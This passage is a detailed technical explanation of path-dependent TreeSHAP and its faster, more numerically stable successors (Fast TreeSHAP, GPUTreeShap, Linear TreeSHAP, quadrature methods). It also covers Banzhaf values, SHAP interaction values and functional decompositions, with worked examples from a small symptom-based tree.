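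| UNWIND fever from the full list | 0.4 | 0.5 | | 0.9 |
| UNWIND cough from the full list | 0.25 | 0.5 | | 0.75 |

When neither symptom is known, the leaf's share is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When one is known, the share is 0.8 or 0.5, depending on which, and the average is 0.65. When both are known, the share is 1. Dividing each of these three values by three gives the weights in the full list.

To remove fever, UNWIND first computes w′[1] = 0.333 × 3/2 = 0.5. It then subtracts from w[1] the part that came from sets without fever, 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.083, which leaves 0.133, and multiplies by 3 to get w′[0] = 0.4. The result is the list EXTEND produces for cough alone. Removing cough restores the list from before cough was added.

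Fever gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 80 = 36, and cough gets 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) × 80 = 12. Listing the subsets in the previous section gave the same values.

A patient with only a fever never reaches the leaf worth 80, but that leaf produces both of the patient's attributions. Cough now has o = 0, so the second EXTEND gives weights of 0.133, 0.133 and 0. Removing fever leaves weights of 0.4 and 0, so fever gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 80 = 16. Removing cough uses the rule for o = 0 and again leaves 0.25 and 0.5, so cough gets 0.75 × (0 − 0.8) × 80 = −48.

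The attributions from one leaf add up to the leaf's value times the difference between its share when all features are known and its share when none are. For the patient with both symptoms, this is 80 × (1 − 0.4) = 48, and for the patient with only a fever, it is 80 × (0 − 0.4) = −32. Adding these totals over all the leaves gives the prediction minus the baseline, so the algorithm has local accuracy.

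### Features that a path tests more than once

If a node tests a feature already in the record, EXTEND alone would give the wrong result, because it would treat the two tests as two features and include sets in which the answer to only one test is known.

Suppose the earlier path, which tests for an age over 40 and over 60, also tests for a cough with a cover fraction of 0.8. The leaf's value is 80, and the patient passes all three tests. Age should have a single entry with z = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which gives 57.6 for age and 9.6 for cough. With two separate entries for age, cough would get only 8.8, and the two age entries would add up to 58.4. The total would still be right, so checking it against the prediction wouldn't reveal the mistake.

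At every internal node, the algorithm therefore searches the record for the feature the node splits on. If it finds the feature, it saves the old z and o, calls UNWIND to remove the entry, and multiplies the old values into the new ones before the next EXTEND. Once a row has failed one test of a feature, that feature's o stays at 0 for the rest of the path.

*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) merges a path's repeated tests of the same feature before the traversal starts. These tests reduce to one range with a lower and an upper bound. Since the order of the features on a path doesn't matter, the method sorts each path by feature and combines neighbouring entries for the same feature.

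### A misprint in the preprints

In all three preprints that introduced TreeSHAP, EXTEND mishandles the length of the record. The 2018 and 2019 versions set l to the length before the new entry is added, then divide by l instead of l + 1. The loop in the 2018 version also starts one place too low. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version has the right fractions but writes the new entry one place too far along.

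Following the 2018 pseudocode literally on the fever-first tree gives fever 60 and cough 24. These add up to 84, but they should add up to 48, the prediction minus the baseline. The printed UNWIND is correct, so it doesn't reverse the printed EXTEND, which contains the error.

The Python code in SHAP's documentation divides by the right number and reproduces the weights in the trace above. Yang also prints the corrected fractions, as do Mitchell and colleagues, so both papers are safer to program from. A quick test for any new implementation is to extend the record with m features that all have z = o = 1, which should give m + 1 equal weights of 1/(m + 1). Lundberg and colleagues checked their implementation against the brute-force formula on models with fewer than 15 features.

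### What the algorithm assumes about the model

The product of z's and o's exists only if every node tests a single feature. Some trees test combinations, such as whether the sum of two blood values exceeds a threshold. If only one of the two values is known, the result of the test is only partly determined, and no pair of numbers per feature can describe it. Mitchell and colleagues also assume two branches per node, but the formulas would work with more, since each branch would still have a cover fraction and a value of o.

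The second assumption is that the model's output is a sum or average of its trees' outputs, since the algorithm explains each tree separately.

Boosted classifiers meet this condition only before their last step. Their trees add up to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and the model then converts this sum to a probability. TreeSHAP explains the sum, and the SHAP documentation gives this "raw" output of the trees as the default. In Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 example, an XGBoost model with 500 trees predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the attributions are in log-odds.

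Attributions in log-odds can't be converted to probabilities one at a time. Suppose a patient's baseline is −2 and fever and cough each add 1.5, for a total of 1. The probability rises from 12% to 38% with the first symptom and from 38% to 73% with the second. The same 1.5 therefore adds 26 percentage points for whichever symptom is counted first and 35 for the other.

The algorithm can't be applied directly to probabilities either, because the average probability depends on which combination of leaves a patient reaches across the trees, and the cover counts describe each tree separately. The background-data version can explain probabilities because it runs complete rows through the model. A random forest that averages its trees' predicted probabilities doesn't have this problem.

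### Counting the steps

EXTEND and UNWIND each make one pass over the weights. There are at most D + 1 weights in a tree of depth D, so both take a number of steps proportional to D.

A tree with L leaves and two branches per internal node has L − 1 internal nodes, so 2L − 1 nodes in all. At each node on the way down, the algorithm copies the record, calls EXTEND, searches for a repeated feature and calls UNWIND if it finds one. This takes on the order of D steps per node and L·D steps per tree. At each leaf, the algorithm also calls UNWIND for up to D features, which takes on the order of D² steps per leaf and L·D² steps per tree. Most of the steps are therefore at the leaves, and T trees take on the order of T·L·D² steps.

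In a full tree of depth 10, for example, the work at the 1,024 leaves takes about 100,000 steps, while the calls to EXTEND at all 2,047 nodes take at most about 20,000. Making a prediction with the same tree takes 10 steps, because it follows a single path. Explaining a prediction therefore takes far more computation than making it, and Mitchell and colleagues note that it can take longer than training the model.

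The bound is polynomial in the size of the tree, but a full tree has 2^D leaves, so the time for full trees grows exponentially with depth. In a balanced tree, D is about log₂ L, and the bound becomes L·(log L)². In the most lopsided tree, where every internal node has at least one leaf child, D is L − 1 and the bound becomes L³.

The bound is loose when paths repeat features. The record has one entry per distinct feature, so the largest number of distinct features on any path can replace D. In the XGBoost model mentioned earlier, this lowers the factor from 28² = 784 to 13² = 169.

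Memory is a much smaller concern, because the algorithm finishes one branch before starting the next and holds only the records along the current path. Their lengths run from 1 to D + 1 and add up to about D²/2. With the M attributions, the total is on the order of D² + M, excluding the model itself. It doesn't grow with the number of trees or leaves, because each new branch reuses the space of the last one. The Python code in SHAP's documentation reserves one block of memory for all the records. For trees of depth 10, that block has room for 78 entries of four numbers each.

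### How long it took in practice

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. By the formula above, full trees of that depth would need about 100 million steps, which means running more than a billion steps a second. The trees were probably much smaller, since boosted trees rarely grow every branch to the maximum depth. In one of Yang's XGBoost models, with a maximum depth of 12, the trees had 211 leaves on average, compared with 4,096 for a full tree.

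Yang also timed the original algorithm on random forests of 100 trees with four different maximum depths, trained on census data. The times are for explaining 10,000 rows on one processor core, and the last column shows them divided by the number of rows and leaves.

| Maximum depth | Leaves in the forest | Seconds | Microseconds per row and leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,549 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 14,004 | 61 | 0.44 |
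| 12 | 57,913 | 480 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 140,653 | 1,806 | 1.28 |

As the maximum depth quadrupled, the time per leaf rose about eightfold, between the fourfold increase of a linear algorithm and the sixteenfold increase the bound allows. Many paths end before the maximum depth or test the same feature again, so their records are shorter than D. Most of the increase in total time came from the number of leaves, which rose 91-fold.

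At these speeds, explaining a few predictions is immediate, but explaining a whole customer base can take hours. LinkedIn, where Yang worked, had a model with 400 trees of depth up to 12 that scored 20 million members every week. Yang estimated that explaining all those scores with the original algorithm would take about 15 hours on a server with 100 cores.

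## Faster and numerically stable versions of the algorithm

TreeSHAP takes about D² steps at every leaf, most of them inside UNWIND, and these steps account for the 15 hours that Yang estimated for LinkedIn's weekly scores. Later versions of path-dependent TreeSHAP call UNWIND less often, run it in parallel or replace it with something that takes less computation. They are all meant to compute the same values, so they differ only in speed, memory use and numerical error.

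### Skipping failed tests and storing the rest

Fast TreeSHAP v1, the simpler of Yang's two algorithms, skips the sets that contribute nothing because the row fails a test on one of their features. It leaves these failed features out of the list of weights and keeps a single running product of their zero fractions. This shortens the lists and handles all the failed features on a path with one calculation, whereas the original algorithm calls UNWIND for each.

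At each node a row can take only one of the two branches, so it passes about half the tests on a path, averaged over the leaves of a full tree. Making half as many calls, each on a list half as long, should take a quarter of the steps. The measured speedup was smaller, about 1.5 times, probably because the rest of the traversal takes as long as before. The bound on running time is still L·D² per tree.

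Fast TreeSHAP v2 moves most of the computation to a preparation stage. A row affects the weighted total that UNWIND produces only through the set of features whose tests it passes. A path with d different features has 2^d such sets, so the algorithm can compute the totals for all of them once, store them, and look them up for each new row.

In the fever-first tree, the leaf worth 80 needs only three stored totals: 0.5 for no passed features, 0.75 for fever and 0.9 for cough. The last two are the sums that UNWIND computed in the trace. For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 80 = 36. For a patient with only a fever, the failed cough test contributes a factor of 0.8, its zero fraction, so fever gets 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) × 80 = 16 and cough gets −0.75 × 0.8 × 80 = −48. The same three totals give the attributions for patients with only a cough or neither symptom.

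After the preparation, each row takes on the order of L·D steps per tree. The method stores up to L·2^D numbers, which is about a million for a full tree of depth 10 and 4.3 billion for depth 16, although real trees are usually much smaller than full ones. Yang found v2 practical up to about depth 16 on an ordinary laptop. The preparation saves time overall after roughly 2^(D+1)/D rows, which is 22 rows at depth 6, 205 at depth 10 and 2,341 at depth 14.

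v2 was about 2.5 times as fast as the original, and up to 3 times as fast on new rows when the tables already existed. At 2.5 times the speed, the LinkedIn job would take about 6 hours. But v2 is impractical for deeper trees. Mohammadi and colleagues stopped it after 300 seconds on a forest of depth 20 with 51,099 leaves, whereas v1 needed 18 milliseconds per row. The later algorithm Woodelf also has a preparation stage that is exponential in depth.

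### Packing paths onto a graphics processor

GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell and colleagues, keeps the original arithmetic but runs it on a graphics processor (GPU), which has thousands of simple threads. Each path from the root to a leaf can be processed separately, so the program splits every tree into its paths and gives each feature on a path its own thread.

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. If each path had its own warp, with one thread per feature, a path with five features would leave 27 threads idle. GPUTreeShap therefore packs several short paths into each warp. It has to do this packing before it can explain any predictions, and a path with more than 32 features doesn't fit in a warp.

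Wettenstein and colleagues timed GPUTreeShap on 1,000 rows and 11 XGBoost models, using an Nvidia V100 GPU. For eight of the models, it was 1.9 to 4.9 times as fast as XGBoost's TreeSHAP on a CPU. For the other three, all small, it took at least twice as long, though neither version took more than 0.01 seconds. A twelfth model was too deep for GPUTreeShap to handle.

### One polynomial for each leaf

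Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Linear TreeShap* (2022), removed one of the two factors of D without an exponential table. They represent each leaf by a polynomial with one factor for each feature on its path:

c × (1 + q₁y) × (1 + q₂y) × …

Here c is the leaf's contribution to the baseline, and qⱼ is the factor for learning feature j, as in the earlier formula for v(S). The power of y counts the known features, because each term of the expanded product takes either 1 (feature unknown) or qⱼy (feature known) from each factor. Yu and colleagues write each factor as qⱼ + y, which reverses the order of the coefficients but doesn't change the result, because the Shapley weights are symmetric.

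The leaf worth 80 has c = 32, and q is 2 for fever and 1.25 for cough. Its polynomial is

32 × (1 + 2y) × (1 + 1.25y) = 32 + 104y + 80y²

The 32 is v with nothing known, the 104 is the sum of the two values with one symptom known (64 and 40), and the 80 is v with both known.

Dividing out fever's factor leaves 32 + 40y. The path has two features, so each Shapley weight is ½ and the weighted sum of the coefficients is 36. Multiplying by fever's q − 1 = 1 gives its contribution, 36. Dividing out cough's factor instead leaves 32 + 64y, whose weighted sum is 48, and multiplying by cough's q − 1 = 0.25 gives a contribution of 12.

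So far this only restates the original algorithm, with multiplication for EXTEND and division for UNWIND. Linear TreeSHAP saves time by adding the leaves' polynomials together before dividing. All the leaves on the fever side of a test for fever share the same q for fever unless the tree tests for fever again further down, so the algorithm can sum their polynomials on its way back to the root and divide out the factor for fever once. In a full tree of depth 10 that never repeats a feature on a path, the original calls UNWIND 10,240 times at the leaves, while Linear TreeSHAP divides once for each of the tree's 2,046 branches. Each division takes on the order of D steps, so the total is on the order of L·D.

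Leaves with different numbers of features need different Shapley weights, so the algorithm can't add their polynomials directly. It first multiplies the shorter ones by 1 + y, the factor for a feature that the path never tests (q = 1). Such a feature doesn't change the other features' Shapley values. For fever, (32 + 40y) × (1 + y) = 32 + 72y + 40y², and the weights for three features (⅓, ⅙ and ⅓) again give 36. When a path tests a feature a second time, the algorithm adds the contribution with the new q and subtracts the one with the old q.

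Linear TreeSHAP also keeps each operation down to D steps by storing a polynomial as its values at a fixed set of points instead of as a list of coefficients. It can then add, multiply and divide point by point. But the Shapley weights apply to the coefficients, so the algorithm has to convert the values back.

In tests by Yu and colleagues on two datasets, with trees of depth 2 to 18, Linear TreeSHAP was faster than the original TreeSHAP and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP.

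### How rounding errors ruin the result

The conversion back to coefficients causes serious numerical problems. Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits (double precision) or about 7 (single precision), and some calculations magnify the resulting rounding errors. The *condition number* of a matrix measures how much these errors can grow when one solves equations with that matrix.

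Linear TreeSHAP has to invert a *Vandermonde matrix*, in which each row holds the powers 1, y, y² and so on of a point y. With real-valued points, the matrix's condition number grows exponentially with its size. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that it exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. Linear TreeSHAP uses Chebyshev points, a standard spacing close to the best available, but this only delays the growth.

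Li and colleagues compared Linear TreeSHAP with their own TreeGrad-Shap on trees trained with 11 features, few enough to compute the true Shapley values by brute force. Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to 10^15 times larger than TreeGrad-Shap's. Since TreeGrad-Shap is accurate to about 15 digits, Linear TreeSHAP's errors were at worst as large as the attributions themselves. To limit the problem, the published code of Linear TreeSHAP already uses a separate, smaller matrix for each polynomial degree, which adds on the order of D³ steps.

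Complex numbers allow a better choice of points. Points spaced evenly around the unit circle give a condition number of exactly 1. Li and colleagues tried these too, but some intermediate numbers became too small for the computer to represent, and the error grew from 10⁻⁸ with 35 points to about 10 with 65.

Local accuracy can be checked on models of any size. Mohammadi and colleagues measured its largest violation on random forests of increasing size. For Linear TreeSHAP with 10 features, the violation rose from 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 10 leaves to about 10 with 10,000 leaves. It reached 700 with 100 features and 100,000 leaves. The trees with more leaves were also deeper, and depth makes the matrix worse conditioned. For their own method, QuadraSHAP, the violation stayed at about 10⁻¹³ throughout.

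They also trained forests with trees up to 100 tests deep to classify texts by the words they contain. These forests output probabilities, so no attribution should be larger than 1.

| Method | Largest violation of local accuracy, four forests of depth 100 | Milliseconds per text, largest forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP | about 10⁹ | 1,707 |
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | about 10⁹ | 1,621 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ | 87 |
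| QuadraSHAP | at most 10⁻¹³ | 61 |

The original algorithm therefore has a milder form of the same weakness. Wettenstein and colleagues found that XGBoost's implementation became unstable beyond depth 32 on a model that classifies pictures of clothes.

The errors come from UNWIND, which computes each weight from the one above it and so multiplies any error in w′[k] by z(m − k)/k. In the lower half of the list, (m − k)/k is greater than 1, so errors grow unless z is small. On a path with 41 features, an error that enters halfway down the list can be up to 1.4 × 10¹¹ times larger at the bottom. This worst case requires z to be close to 1, which happens when nearly all the training rows pass the test. Text models come close to this case because most texts lack any given word, which may be why the errors in the table are so large.

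These improvements matter little for shallow trees. The original algorithm ran without problems on the one text forest with a maximum depth of 20, and many boosted models have a depth of 6.

### Banzhaf values as a stabler alternative

One response is to compute Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all subsets of the other features, weighting each subset equally. Adam Karczmarz and colleagues argued for using Banzhaf values in a 2022 paper on feature importance in tree models. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, the paper showed that Banzhaf values often explain tree models much as Shapley values do and are less sensitive to rounding.

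Equal weights remove the need to sort subsets by size. Each of the other features is known in half of the subsets, so it contributes an average factor of (1 + q)/2, and a feature's Banzhaf value at a leaf is

c × (qᵢ − 1) × Π (1 + qⱼ)/2

where the product runs over the other features on the path. There is no list of weights to unwind and no matrix to invert. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the Banzhaf values of all features in on the order of L steps per tree.

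The disadvantage of Banzhaf values is that they lose local accuracy. In the earlier model with three symptoms, a symptom adds 10, 20 or 40 when zero, one or two others are known. The Shapley weights for these cases are ⅓ each, so every symptom gets 23.3 and the three add up to 70, the difference between the prediction of 80 and the baseline of 10. The Banzhaf weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, so every symptom gets 22.5 and the total is only 67.5.

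Equal weights can also hide differences between leaves. The two leaves in the earlier table have the same plain total of 1.32, and the Shapley weights gave 0.39 and 0.31, but the Banzhaf average is 0.33 at both. These two problems may not matter to someone who only wants to rank features, but they probably will to someone who has to account for a whole prediction, such as a lender explaining a credit score.

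Karczmarz and colleagues also described an L·D algorithm for Shapley values in an appendix. It doesn't use a Vandermonde matrix, but Li and colleagues found that one of its steps amounts to solving an equally ill-conditioned set of equations.

### Shapley values as an integral

Shapley values can be computed with the stability of Banzhaf values. A feature's *weighted Banzhaf value* is its average effect when each other feature is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The ordinary Banzhaf value is the case p = ½. Averaging the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

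Suppose each feature arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p, so i's expected effect is its weighted Banzhaf value for p. Averaging over p gives the Shapley value. The formulas also match, because the integral of pᵏ(1 − p)^(d−1−k) from 0 to 1 is k!(d − 1 − k)!/d!, the Shapley weight for a set of k features.

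For a leaf, the average factor of another feature is now 1 − p + pq, or 1 + (q − 1)p. This gives

φᵢ = c × (qᵢ − 1) × ∫ Π (1 + (qⱼ − 1)p) dp

with p running from 0 to 1 and the product again over the other features on the path. In the fever-first tree:

- fever gets 32 × 1 × ∫ (1 + 0.25p) dp = 32 × 1.125 = 36;
- cough gets 32 × 0.25 × ∫ (1 + p) dp = 8 × 1.5 = 12.

The integrand is a polynomial in p, which *Gauss–Legendre quadrature* can integrate without computing its coefficients. This method evaluates the polynomial at a few specific points and takes a weighted average of the results. With n points, it is exact for every polynomial up to degree 2n − 1.

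In the three-symptom model, c is 10 and every q is 2, so a symptom's Shapley value is 10 × ∫ (1 + p)² dp. The integrand has degree 2, so two equally weighted points, p = 0.211 and p = 0.789, are enough. 10 × (1 + p)² is 14.67 at the first point and 31.99 at the second, and the average is 23.33, as before. Evaluating it only at p = ½ would give 22.5, the Banzhaf value.

TreeGrad-Shap, Quadrature-TreeSHAP and QuadraSHAP all work this way. Li and colleagues developed TreeGrad-Shap in a paper mainly about another way to rank features. For Quadrature-TreeSHAP, Wettenstein and colleagues derived the formula from weighted Banzhaf values. For QuadraSHAP, Mohammadi and colleagues derived it for any model that is a sum of products, including trees. On path-dependent trees, the three methods evaluate the same polynomial at the same points if they use the same number of points.

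The traversal resembles that of Linear TreeSHAP. On the way down, the algorithm keeps one running product for each quadrature point and multiplies it by the factor of each newly tested feature. On the way back up, it adds the products from the two children, divides out the factor of the feature tested at the node, and takes the weighted average over the points.

These steps are safe because the quadrature points p lie strictly between 0 and 1 and q is never negative. Every factor is therefore at least 1 − p, which is positive, so the algorithm never divides by zero. The products and weighted averages at a leaf involve only positive numbers apart from the leaf's own value and qᵢ − 1, so the cancellation between large numbers of opposite sign that makes UNWIND inaccurate doesn't occur there.

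### Why eight points are enough

A path with d different features gives a polynomial of degree d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough for an exact result. TreeGrad-Shap and QuadraSHAP use roughly this many, which makes their running time proportional to L·D. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight, so its running time is proportional to L alone.

Eight quadrature points give exact values for paths with up to 16 different features, which was enough for ten of the 12 models that Wettenstein and colleagues tested. In the other two, paths had up to 18 and 48 different features.

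For longer paths, eight points give a good approximation because the integrand is smooth and the error of Gauss–Legendre quadrature falls very quickly with more points. On the model with 48 features on a path, six points gave acceptable accuracy, and more than eight brought no practical improvement. XGBoost returns single-precision numbers, so an error much below 10⁻⁷ would be lost in rounding. In a higher-precision comparison on nine of the models, including the one with 48 features on a path, the eight-point results differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

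Eight points are less accurate in some constructed cases. If a row fails the tests on all 48 features of a path, the integrand is (1 − p)⁴⁷, whose integral is 1/48, and eight points give a result about 2% too low. The resulting error in each attribution is only 0.04% of the leaf's contribution to the baseline.

The eight-point rule includes no check for such a case. Mohammadi and colleagues derived an error bound that users can compute from the factors in advance and use to choose the number of points. The bound matters most outside tree models, where one product can have thousands of factors. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact result takes 198,033 points and about five minutes per patient on a GPU. With at most 53 points, the calculation took 0.36 seconds, and the bound guaranteed a quadrature error below 10⁻⁶.

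### Measured speed and the version in XGBoost

Wettenstein and colleagues built their 12 benchmark models from four datasets: census records, California house prices, forest cover and pictures of clothes. Each dataset has a small model, a large one, and a "sparse" one with deep, lopsided trees. On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP explained 1,000 rows 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as XGBoost's previous TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84.

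| Model | Maximum depth | Most features on a path | TreeSHAP (s) | Quadrature-TreeSHAP (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, small | 6 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| House prices, large | 16 | 8 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 3.78 |
| Census, large | 16 | 14 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.00 |
| Clothes, large | 16 | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 9.19 |
| Clothes, sparse | 52 | 48 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 10.59 |

The gain in these models rises with the number of different features on a path, as expected from removing a factor of D². The change makes little difference for small models with shallow trees.

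In Python versions of both methods, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast as TreeGrad-Shap, even on models for which TreeGrad-Shap needed only three or four evaluation points. Much of the difference must therefore come from the programming rather than from using fewer points. A fixed number of points makes efficient code easier to write, because modern processors can apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

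On a GPU, using a fixed number of points also removes the need to pack paths of different lengths into warps. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap on the 11 models that both could handle.

The GPU result depends on the workload, however. Mohammadi and colleagues tested batches of at most 64 rows. For a single tree with 16,384 leaves and a batch of ten rows, XGBoost's Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 122 milliseconds, GPUTreeShap took 22 and QuadraSHAP took 2. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute QuadraSHAP's lead over XGBoost to the implementation, since the two methods do essentially the same calculation. XGBoost rebuilds its representation of the trees and sends it to the GPU at every call, whereas QuadraSHAP keeps its representation on the GPU. For a forest of 32 small trees with 100 features and a batch of 64 rows, XGBoost was faster than QuadraSHAP.

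XGBoost has replaced its CPU code for TreeSHAP with Quadrature-TreeSHAP. Wettenstein and colleagues announced the change for the first release after 3.2.0, when the GPU version was still in progress. Mohammadi and colleagues verified that version 3.4.1 also uses the new method on GPUs. Users call the same function as before. The SHAP package passes path-dependent requests for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so its users get the new method when they update XGBoost.

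In the table below, L is the number of leaves, D the maximum depth and M the number of features in the model. Time and memory are given as orders of magnitude per tree, and time is also per row.

| Method | Time | Memory | Numerical stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP | L·D² | D² + M | Unreliable on deep trees (beyond depth 32 in one test) |
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | L·D², with about a quarter of the steps | D² + M | Fails at depth 100, like the original |
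| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | L·D, after L·D·2^D steps of preparation | L·2^D | Rarely the limit, because memory runs out first |
| GPUTreeShap | L·D², spread over many threads | L·D | Errors up to 7 × 10⁻⁶ in one test; at most 32 features per path |
| Linear TreeSHAP | L·D, plus D³ in the published code | D² + M | Errors grow exponentially with depth |
| TreeGrad-Shap | L·D | L | Close to double precision |
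| QuadraSHAP | L·D | D² + M | Close to double precision |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | L, with eight points | D + M | Close to single precision in XGBoost |
| Banzhaf values (Li and colleagues) | L | L | Stable, but without local accuracy |

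## Separating interactions from the effects of single features

All of these algorithms return one number per feature, and very different models can produce the same numbers. Model A gives points only to patients with both fever and cough. An additive model could instead start at −40 and add 60 points for each symptom, whether or not the other is present, so that it scores 80 for both, 20 for one and −40 for neither. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, both models have a baseline of 20 and give fever and cough 30 each for a patient with both. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that the SHAP values of a single prediction are not enough to tell such models apart.

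### Interaction values for pairs

To separate the two cases, Lundberg and colleagues borrowed the Shapley interaction index from game theory. For features i and j, and a set S of known features that contains neither, the joint effect is

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is zero if i adds the same amount whether or not j is known. The SHAP interaction value is half of a weighted average of the joint effects:

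Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × ∇ᵢⱼ(S)

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out both features. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features, so Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ are equal. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values with all other features.

In the fever-first tree, the only possible S is the empty set. For a patient with both symptoms, the joint effect is 80 − 64 − 40 + 32 = 8, split equally between fever and cough. Subtracting each feature's share of 4 from its Shapley value leaves main effects of 36 − 4 = 32 for fever and 12 − 4 = 8 for cough. The joint effect is 20 in Model A and 0 in the additive model.

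The rule for unknown features can change even the sign of an interaction. With the same 100 patients as before, the results for a patient with both symptoms are:

| Rule for unknown features | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever-first tree | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Path-dependent, cough-first tree | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Marginal expectation | 8 | 8 | 32 |
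| Conditional expectation | 32 | 32 | −16 |

The symptoms reinforce each other under the marginal expectation because the model adds points only when both are present. Under the conditional expectation, they overlap, because a patient with one symptom probably has the other, so confirming the second adds less to the expected score.

To compute these values, Lundberg and colleagues regrouped the four terms of the joint effect into the effect of i when j is known minus the effect of i when j is unknown. Fever adds 40 when the cough is known and 32 when it isn't, and half the difference is 4. The algorithm therefore runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature j, once with j fixed as known and once as unknown. Φᵢⱼ is half the difference between the two results for i.

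Two runs of TreeSHAP give the interactions of feature j with all other features, so M features take 2M runs. The total is on the order of T·M·L·D² steps, M times as many as for ordinary SHAP values. The kidney disease model with 333 features would need 666 runs per prediction.

### Splitting the whole model into terms

Interactions can involve more than two features. A *functional decomposition* writes the model as a constant, plus a function of each single feature, plus a function of each pair, each triple and so on:

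f(x) = m₀ + Σ mᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ mᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ mᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Many such sums give the same model, since one can move part of a single-feature term into a pairwise term or vice versa. A value function v determines one of them. The constant is v(∅), and the term for any other set of features S is v(S) minus the terms for all proper subsets of S. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that, conversely, every decomposition corresponds to exactly one value function.

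In the earlier model with three symptoms, v is 10, 20, 40 or 80 when zero, one, two or three symptoms are known. Each single term is 20 − 10 = 10. Each pairwise term is 40 − 10 − 10 − 10 = 10, and the three-way term is 80 − 10 − 30 − 30 = 10.

The SHAP values follow directly from these terms. Suppose one reveals the features in random order. A term enters v when the last of its features becomes known, and each of its features is equally likely to be the last. A feature therefore gets all of its own term, half of each pairwise term that involves it, a third of each three-way term, and so on:

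φᵢ = mᵢ + ½ Σ mᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ mᵢⱼₖ + …

For one of the three symptoms, the formula gives 10 + ½ × 20 + ⅓ × 10 = 23.3, as before. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) derived it in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* with the marginal expectation as the value function, and Bordt and von Luxburg derived it for value functions in general.

SHAP interaction values only partly achieve this decomposition. In the three-symptom model, two symptoms have a joint effect of 10 when the third is unknown and 20 when it is known. The average is 15, so each symptom gets 7.5 from each of its two pairs. Subtracting that total of 15 from the symptom's SHAP value of 23.3 leaves a main effect of 8.3, although learning about that symptom alone raises the prediction by 10. The main effect differs because a table of pairs has no entry for the three-way term, which therefore distorts the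 other entries.

Bordt and von Luxburg extended the pairwise values to interactions of up to n features and called the results n-Shapley values. If the model has no interactions of more than n features, these values equal the terms of the decomposition under the marginal expectation. Under the conditional expectation, this equality also requires the features to be independent. Pairwise values therefore capture all the interactions in trees of depth 2, but XGBoost's default depth is 6, which allows interactions of up to six features.

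### Whether the merged number misleads

Hiabu and colleagues argue that SHAP values mislead because they merge a feature's own term with its share of the interaction terms. Their example is the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. For a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the marginal SHAP value of x₁ is 0, because its own term (0.4) and its half of the pairwise term (−0.4) cancel. Liu and colleagues later used the same function in their simulations.

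The model uses x₁ even though the feature's SHAP value for this row is 0. A plot of x₁'s SHAP values over many rows would show the effect, but Hiabu and colleagues argue that this doesn't fix the explanation of the single row. They conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation must specify all interactions to be meaningful.

The example shows that a small SHAP value can hide two large effects of opposite sign, but it is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from it. The effects can cancel even when the features are uncorrelated, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 also give a SHAP value of 0 in that case. The 0 is correct because learning x₁ first raises the prediction by 0.4, learning it second lowers the prediction by 0.4, and the SHAP value is the average of the two.

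The same cancellation affects global importance, which people usually measure by averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows. Hiabu and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute size of each term instead. In their XGBoost model of bike rentals, the working-day feature has no main effect but interacts strongly with the hour. On working days, people rent more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The model also has a three-way term, in which temperature and hour interact more strongly on days off.

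One can also delete terms from a trained model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that rise by 1 unit per weekly working hour, with an extra 20 units for men. Men work 40 hours on average and women 30. The model's median predictions for men and women differed by 29.8. Retraining without the sex feature left the gap at 29.8, because working hours predict sex almost perfectly. Dropping every term that involves sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units due to the difference in hours. This approach treats the difference in hours as a legitimate reason for a difference in pay, and assumes that sex influences hours and not the reverse.

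Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting the full decomposition. Their FastPD algorithm computes v for every subset of the features in a tree, so once it has computed the SHAP values, the separate terms require almost no extra computation.

### Algorithms for higher orders

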